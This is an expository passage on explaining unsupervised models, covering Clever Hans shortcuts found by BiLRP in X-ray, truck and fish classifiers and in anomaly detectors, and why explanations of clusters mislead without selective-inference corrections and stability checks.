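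The classifier's accuracy on the test images was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It got every NIH image right but scored 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it called 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images (40%) positive. With so few images, the true rate of this error could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Every positive image came from GitHub, so a rule that called all GitHub images positive and all NIH images negative would score 82% on the same test, not far below the classifier.

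BiLRP showed that when PubMedCLIP gave two COVID-positive images similar representations, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both scans, not from the lungs. This flaw affects the classifier because its score for a new image is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images, plus a constant. Most of the negative training images came from the NIH and had annotations in the upper right corner. The COVID-negative GitHub images had different annotations, so the classifier often failed to label them negative.

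Comparing accuracy by source also reveals the problem, but only if someone knows where each image came from and thinks to check. BiLRP can be used without knowing an image's source or diagnosis. However, a person has to inspect the explanations, and the published examples cover only selected pairs of images. Heatmaps of the classifier's decisions, averaged over groups of patients, support the same conclusion.

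Covering part of the image is a more direct test. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well with the lungs hidden as with them visible. Those networks were first trained on ordinary photographs, so the problem isn't limited to PubMedCLIP.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues ran the reverse test on photographs by adding the suspicious feature to every image. They compared CLIP, a network trained on labels, and two models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, that learn by giving similar representations to two random crops of the same picture. On top of each, they trained a linear classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish.

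BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks to a logo in the lower left corner of both. All three unsupervised networks matched the fish photographs based on the people in them, using faces in CLIP's case and bodies in the other two.

| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
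| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points (18 of the 400 test images) and hardly affected the other networks. After the change, 55% of CLIP's errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the others.

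The fish result is harder to interpret. For the column with people, the researchers kept only photographs in which a detector had found a person, and reduced the weight of the larger classes so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the species. Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% on the full set to 75.6%, and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. But every network, including the one trained on labels, also scored lower on photographs without people than on the full set. Both subsets can score below the full set only if the classes are weighted differently, so some of the drop presumably comes from the weighting. SimCLR did no worse with people than without them. Barlow Twins scored 5.5 points lower with people than without, which suggests that people mislead it.

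The kinds of mistakes are better evidence. On photographs with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins mistook the fish for one of the six species people most often pose with in more than 70% of their errors, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to the training methods and less to the data. Captions often mention what a logo or a face reveals, so training on them encourages CLIP to emphasise both. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops by the person alone. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

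### Explaining a distance-based anomaly score

The third case is quality control in factories. An anomaly detector, trained only on images of good products, scores how unusual each item is, and items above some threshold count as defective. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, whose score is a soft minimum of the squared distances to the good examples uⱼ. A large γ makes the nearest examples dominate the soft minimum. NEON uses the same formula for the distance to a cluster in kernel k-means, with the cluster's members in place of the good examples.

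The explanation first divides the score among the good examples uⱼ in proportion to exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²), so the nearest ones get the largest shares. It then divides each example's share among the features in proportion to their squared differences from x. Suppose the good examples are (0, 3) and (1, 1), and γ is 0.1. Their squared distances from x = (0, 4) are 1 and 10, which makes the score 4.5.

| Good example | Share of the score | To feature 1 | To feature 2 |
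|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

So x is unusual almost entirely because of feature 2. With images, the features are pixels, and the researchers also wanted to know whether the score came mainly from coarse shapes or fine texture. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The transform preserves squared distances, so the score also splits exactly into one share per pattern.

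*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had already found that such detectors can be right for the wrong reasons. The study scored how well the pixels highlighted by each explanation matched the marked defect, and subtracted this from the detection accuracy. One detector, which also used a soft minimum of distances, scored 94.7 out of 100 at finding defective wood, but its explanations scored only about 32. It highlighted the grain of the wood more than the small holes that were the defect. The measure assumes that the explanations are faithful, because a poor explanation of a good detector would give the same gap.

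They traced the failure to distance concentration, which makes the soft minimum behave like an average. The average squared distance to the good examples equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. The detector therefore measures how far a plank is from the average plank, and every plank differs from that average in its grain.

### A better resizing method that hid defects

The 2024 study used MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, and kept the five categories on which D2Neighbors did best, which were bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score was 0.92. The pixel explanations mostly covered the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background, and the wave patterns showed that this part came from fine texture.

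The researchers then changed how the program shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method picks the nearest pixel, which leaves speckles. The new one smooths the picture first and produces better images, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed the fine texture that had been raising every item's score, so many defective items dropped below the threshold.

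The scores fell by very different amounts across categories. The score for wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while the score for pills fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares image patches using a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, mostly because it missed bent bristles on toothbrushes. Choosing the five categories by their scores under the old method makes some decline more likely, but hardly one this large.

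### Two repairs

In an early layer of CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues switched off the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is one pattern detector's output across the whole image. Switching off five restored the accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs was 85.2%. Switching off 20 lowered both to 81.2%.

They blurred every image before training and testing the detectors. Under the new resizing method, this raised D2Neighbors' score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. Blurring could presumably hide a defect that consists only of very fine detail, but the real defects in these categories showed mostly in the middle frequencies.

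Both repairs came from knowing which feature was at fault, which is a good argument for this kind of explanation. Fixing the shared network also helps every classifier built on it later. The study did not try either repair on the X-rays, where mistakes matter most, or on the fish, where the fault is harder to remove because the network had learned little about the fish.

### Importance scores without a label

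BiLRP explains the similarity of two inputs. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, asks which features of a single input shaped its representation. Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients need one number to explain, and a representation has many. Their solution is to hold the representation of x fixed and explain the function

g(z) = φ(x)·φ(z)

at z = x. Dimensions with large values at x count the most. If the underlying method's scores add up to the output, the new scores add up to ‖φ(x)‖² minus a baseline.

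In the small linear network above, φ(x) is (4, 4) for x = (0, 4), so g(z) = 4(z₁ + z₂) + 4z₂ = 4z₁ + 8z₂. With a reference point of (0, 0), the contributions are (0, 32), which sum to ‖φ(x)‖². To explain the similarity between x and the other point, (1, 1), we could replace φ(x) in g with that point's representation, (2, 1). Then g(z) = 2z₁ + 3z₂, and the contributions are (0, 12). The total matches BiLRP's, but the scores don't show that a third of it came from a match with the other point's feature 1.

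Crabbé and van der Schaar also score training examples in three ways. The first weights the nearest neighbours of x in the representation by their similarity to x. The second finds the mixture of training examples that best reproduces the representation of x, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The third estimates how much the model's error on x would change if a training example were missing. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs, the top-ranked examples had the same true label as x much more often than the bottom-ranked ones. Masking the top-ranked features also changed the representation more than masking random ones.

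They then compared networks that had learned from the same digits but for different tasks, such as removing noise, filling in missing parts or naming the digit. Between pairs of networks, the feature scores correlated at 0.31 to 0.44, but the example scores at only 0.06 to 0.12. So a point's neighbours depend heavily on what the network was trained to do, and a list of them explains how the network represents the data more than it explains the data itself.

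In *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiments and confirmed the main claims. Their curves for the small photographs had a different shape from the originals, though important features still beat random ones.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods also explain similarities by scoring pairs of features, one from each input. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) compares BiLRP with integrated Jacobians, which also compute one table of scores per input and multiply the two. To build these tables, integrated Jacobians average the network's sensitivities along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, whereas BiLRP applies its rules layer by layer. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies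 integrated Jacobians to CLIP's similarity between a picture and a sentence.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents FIxLIP, a method that needs no access to the network's layers. FIxLIP hides random parts of the image and the text, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula with one term for every part and one for every pair of parts. The network processes images and texts separately, so m masked images and m masked texts give m² similarities from only 2m runs. An image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens still have 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP usually keeps only the most promising ones. On two standard image collections, explanations with pairs did better than those with only single features.

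Others have found Clever Hans effects in models that predict labels from new kinds of data. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied LRP to networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity and found that models meant to recognise imagined movements relied partly on signals from the eyes. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings.

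### How much of this applies to clusters

The Clever Hans study tested representations and anomaly detectors. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a news release from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, calls clustering a classic unsupervised problem, but its examples are also about representations and anomaly detection.

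For k-means on representations, there is a direct mathematical link. The centroid is the mean of its members' representations, so the dot product of φ(x) with a centroid is the average similarity between x and the cluster's members. NEON's margin over a competing cluster k then becomes

h(k) = 2 · (average similarity to own cluster − average similarity to cluster k) + ‖μ(k)‖² − ‖μ(c)‖².

BiLRP can divide each of these similarities among pairs of pixels. If lettering makes the X-rays in one cluster similar to each other but not to those in the next, the lettering also contributes to the assignment. Lettering that is the same in both clusters cancels out, so a flaw in the similarities doesn't always affect the clusters.

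Kauffmann and colleagues drew a map of the X-rays with t-SNE, a method that places points with similar representations close together. The groups on the map followed the source of the images more than the disease. On a similar map of CLIP's representations, trucks with and without an added logo formed separate groups. These maps suggest that a clustering algorithm could also group images by source or logo, but t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, and the algorithm might divide the same data differently.

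If k-means split the 3,132 X-rays exactly by source, one cluster would contain only COVID-negative images, and the two clusters would match the diagnosis for 94% of the images, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.69. Agreement with known labels, the usual check on a clustering, would therefore not reveal the problem, just as overall accuracy did not reveal it for the classifier.

Relying on the lettering in an X-ray is clearly a mistake for a classifier, which has a task, but k-means only groups points by distance, so a split by hospital is a correct result for those distances. The split becomes a Clever Hans effect when somebody reads the clusters as types of disease.

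An analyst could check for this by adapting the truck experiment, adding the same lettering to every image, reassigning the images to the existing clusters, and counting how many change cluster. This applies the replacement method to part of the image, and it shows whether the lettering affects the assignments without anyone having to interpret a heatmap.

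## Feature explanations for clusters that do not exist

If k-means split X-rays by hospital, the clusters would at least reflect a real difference between the images. But k-means also divides data that contain no groups, and the explanation methods still give reasons for the resulting clusters.

For example, suppose we draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and run k-means with two clusters. K-means cuts the numbers close to their mean, with about 50 on each side. The positive half of this distribution has a mean of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60, and the negative half mirrors it. The centroids are therefore near −0.80 and 0.80, and a t-test of the difference between the two clusters gives

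t = 1.60 / (0.60 · √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13.

A t value above about 2 normally counts as evidence of a difference. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two groups had the same true mean, is below 10⁻²⁰. More data makes the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the number of points and is about 26 with 400 points.

The explanations look equally convincing and their numbers are correct, even though the data have only one group. For a point at 0.5, nearest-centroid analysis gives the feature a contribution of 1.3² − 0.3² = 1.6. A tree with a single cut at 0 reproduces the clusters exactly, and the counterfactual explanation is that a decrease of just over 0.5 would move the point to the other cluster. Splitting the data in two also removes 64% of the total squared distance to the mean, which an analyst could easily take for a good fit.

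### Testing on the data that defined the clusters

The t-test assumes that somebody chose the groups before seeing the values. K-means forms the groups from the values, so the groups differ even if the population has no distinct groups. Statisticians call this double use of the data double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace complaints about it back to the 1940s and cite Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

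They also simulated how double dipping affects confidence intervals for the difference in one feature between two clusters. Intervals that should contain the true difference 90% of the time did so in only 37% of datasets without real groups. The figure rose to 86% with moderately separated groups and 91% with well-separated ones. When groups are far apart, the algorithm finds the same groups in nearly every sample, so double dipping does little harm.

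Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, derived a correction for agglomerative clustering. They assume that each point comes from a normal distribution with its own unknown mean and a known spread shared by all points. The null hypothesis for two clusters is that the average of the members' true means is the same in both. The ordinary test compares the distance between the centroids with the distances expected between two groups fixed in advance.

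That test gives far too many false positives. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) applies a similar test to simulated data drawn from a single normal distribution and divided into three clusters. At a threshold that should give 5% false positives, the test found a difference between two clusters in 85% to 100% of cases.

Holding back half of the data doesn't solve the problem, because the held-back points' own values still decide which group each of them joins. If we cluster 50 of the 100 draws and assign the other 50 to the nearest centroid, the held-back draws again split at about 0, with means near ±0.80, and t is still about 9.

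### Counting only the datasets that give the same clusters

The corrected p-value of Gao and colleagues answers a narrower question: among datasets on which the algorithm returns these same two clusters, how often would the centroids be at least this far apart if the true means were equal? This approach is called selective inference. To make the calculation manageable, the method fixes everything in the data except the distance between the two centroids:

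1. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids, without changing their shapes.
2. Find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters. For most common kinds of agglomerative clustering, this takes a formula and no repeated runs.
3. Using only those distances, calculate the probability of one at least as large as the distance observed.

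In the example of 100 draws, suppose the draw nearest the cut lies 0.01 from it. If the centroids were more than 0.02 closer together, that draw would cross the cut and k-means would return different clusters. The observed distance between the centroids is 1.60, so the same clusters appear only at distances of at least 1.58.

For two fixed groups of 50, the difference between the means has a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability of a difference of at least 1.60 is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and of at least 1.58 about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The corrected p-value is the first probability divided by the second, roughly 0.45, so the data give no evidence of two groups.

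Correcting for k-means is harder because many sequences of intermediate assignments can end in the same clusters. Chen and Witten's *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) avoids listing them all by considering only datasets on which k-means makes the same assignments at every step. This keeps the false positive rate correct, but the test detects fewer real differences.

### Cells of a single type

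Gao and colleagues took 600 memory T cells, a type of immune cell, from a dataset in which the cell types were known. Agglomerative clustering divided them into groups of 64, 428 and 108 cells. The ordinary test found very strong evidence of differences between all three groups, and the corrected test found none. Chen and Gao did the same with mouse brain cells, using a method that clusters a network of nearest neighbours.

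| Cells | Clusters | Ordinary p-values | Corrected p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 memory T cells | 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 200 each of three immune cell types | 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻²⁷ |
| 60 brain cells of one subclass | 2 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.76 |
| 60 each of three brain cell types | 3 | below 10⁻⁵⁴ | 0.0003 to 0.003 |

The corrected tests still found the differences between real cell types. When Chen and Gao increased the single subclass from 60 to 180 cells, the ordinary p-values fell below 10⁻²⁰, but the corrected ones stayed at 0.29 or higher.

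A large corrected p-value does not prove that two clusters are the same. Gao and colleagues also clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the correction raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.59, as it should. But it also raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.71 for two clusters of different species that looked well separated on the plot. The distance between those two clusters was close to the smallest distance that would reproduce the clusters, and the test has little power in such cases.

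The corrections assume that the points are independent and normally distributed, but real data often break these assumptions. Gene activity, for example, comes as counts. The first versions also need the covariance (the spread of each feature and the correlations between features), which analysts in practice estimate from the data. Chen and Gao show that both obvious estimates cause problems. Estimating the covariance within the clusters makes the spread look too small, which gave 16.1% false positives instead of 5%. Estimating it from all the points together makes the spread look too large when real groups exist. In one simulation, the test using this second estimate detected 18% of the real differences, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

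Their own test needs no estimate. It repeatedly rearranges the points of the two clusters while preserving their overall mean and covariance, and keeps the arrangements on which the algorithm returns the same clusters. The p-value is the share of these in which the clusters are at least as well separated as in the real data. The test had a false positive rate of 5.7% and detected 99% of the real differences. It still assumes normal data, and with heavier-tailed data it gave too many false positives after agglomerative clustering but not after k-means.

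### Marker genes in single-cell biology

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Biologists cluster the cells, treat the clusters as candidate cell types, and look for marker genes that are more active in one cluster than in the rest. These marker genes in effect explain a whole cluster by its features, and researchers usually select them using the same data that defined the clusters.

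*Single-cell RNA sequencing identifies stem-like subpopulations and their gene signature*, a study of lung cancer, follows the usual procedure. The researchers compared each cluster with all the remaining cells, using the FindMarkers function of the program Seurat, and kept genes with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 and a minimum difference in activity. The adjustment corrects for testing many genes at once, but not for using the same genes to form the clusters. According to Chen and Witten, Seurat advises users to interpret these p-values cautiously for this reason.

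A cluster can also have false markers when real groups exist. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, simulated two groups that differed only on the first and last of ten correlated features. The k-means clusters also differed on features in between, and the ordinary test gave those features p-values that were far too small. Nearest-centroid analysis would also count those features as contributing, because it uses the same differences between centroids. Chen and Gao's corrected test examines one feature at a time, so it is suited to checking a claim about a particular gene.

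Another remedy is count splitting, which randomly assigns each molecule counted in sequencing to one of two tables, so that every cell appears in both. The analyst clusters the cells with the first table and tests the genes with the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two tables are independent, so a chance difference in the first doesn't carry over to the second. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) extends the idea to three parts.

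The problem remains when a neural network compresses the gene activity before clustering, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) addresses this case. *Cluster LOCO* (2026) also points out that a different clustering algorithm can lead to different marker genes. It proposes scoring each gene by how much it helps the clustering generalise, instead of running a separate test afterwards. Even a valid test does not show that a cluster is a real cell type, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a cluster found in one dataset may not correspond to a stable cell type in others.

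### The same point in another run

Clusters without real groups behind them can also change from one run to the next, and the explanations change with them. Suppose the data form a single round cloud of two independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every straight cut through the middle is about equally good for k-means, so the starting centroids and chance variation in the sample determine the direction of the cut. If the centroids end up at (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0), nearest-centroid analysis gives the point (1, 1) contributions of (3.2, 0). If they end up at (0, −0.8) and (0, 0.8), the contributions are (0, 3.2). The adjusted Rand index between these two clusterings is about 0.

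Feature contributions also depend on feature scaling and the number of clusters. If we double every value of feature 1, k-means will nearly always split the data along that feature, which then receives most of the contribution. In the running example, suppose the analyst asks for a fourth cluster, its centroid lands at (0, 6), and the other three centroids stay where they are. The point x = (0, 4) then moves from A to the new cluster, whose centroid is at a squared distance of only 4. Its contributions under nearest-centroid analysis change from (16, 0) to (0, 12).

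*One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes, clustered 618 findings after reducing them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method with a random element. Three random seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, and the adjusted Rand index between pairs of runs ranged from 0.667 to 0.808. Across 24 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54, and between 33 and 119 findings belonged to no cluster. The settings therefore determined whether some findings had a cluster assignment to explain.

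Such changes can occur even when average agreement is high. In *PASM* (2026), which groups people to predict whether they will evacuate before a hurricane, 20 seeds gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.876, but the number of clusters ranged from 6 to 11. K-means results can also change between runs when the number of clusters is fixed. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) reran k-means from 50 random starts on records of language models' reasoning. In eight runs, the most common cluster for one model's records differed from the original one.

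However, stability does not prove that the groups are real. In the example of 100 draws, the cut always falls close to 0 because there is only one feature to cut. A point at 1 almost never changes sides in a new sample, while a point at 0.05 changes sides about a third of the time. A long, thin cloud with several features behaves the same way.

### Checks before reading an explanation

Before interpreting the explanation for a single point, an analyst can check three things:

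- **Whether structureless data would look the same.** Generate data from one normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, cluster it in the same way, and compare the fit. For a single normally distributed feature and two clusters, the figure to beat is 64%.
- **Whether the two clusters differ.** Run a corrected test on the point's own cluster and the competing cluster in the explanation.
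- **Whether the point stays put.** Repeat the clustering with new seeds, resampled data and other reasonable settings, match the clusters between runs, and count how often the point keeps its assignment. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) did this kind of rerun 100 times with different seeds and another 100 times with a random 80% of the dimensions, though it measured the agreement of whole clusterings.

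The explanation and any surrogate model behind it also need recomputing in each run, because a point's feature contributions can change even if it stays in the same cluster.

An explanation that fails these checks can still be right about the algorithm's decision. The contribution of 1.6 for the point at 0.5 is why k-means put it in the upper cluster. If a school splits its pupils into a taller half and a shorter half for a photograph, height explains why a pupil is in the back row, even though there are not two kinds of pupil. A patient whose insurer has rejected a claim because of its cluster is owed the same sort of explanation, whether or not the cluster is real.

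This defence is sound as long as nobody treats the explanation as a discovery about patients or cells. But feature contributions can be incomplete even as an explanation of the algorithm's decision. In the round cloud, the point (1, 1) is in its cluster partly because of where the centroids started, and no feature contribution accounts for that.
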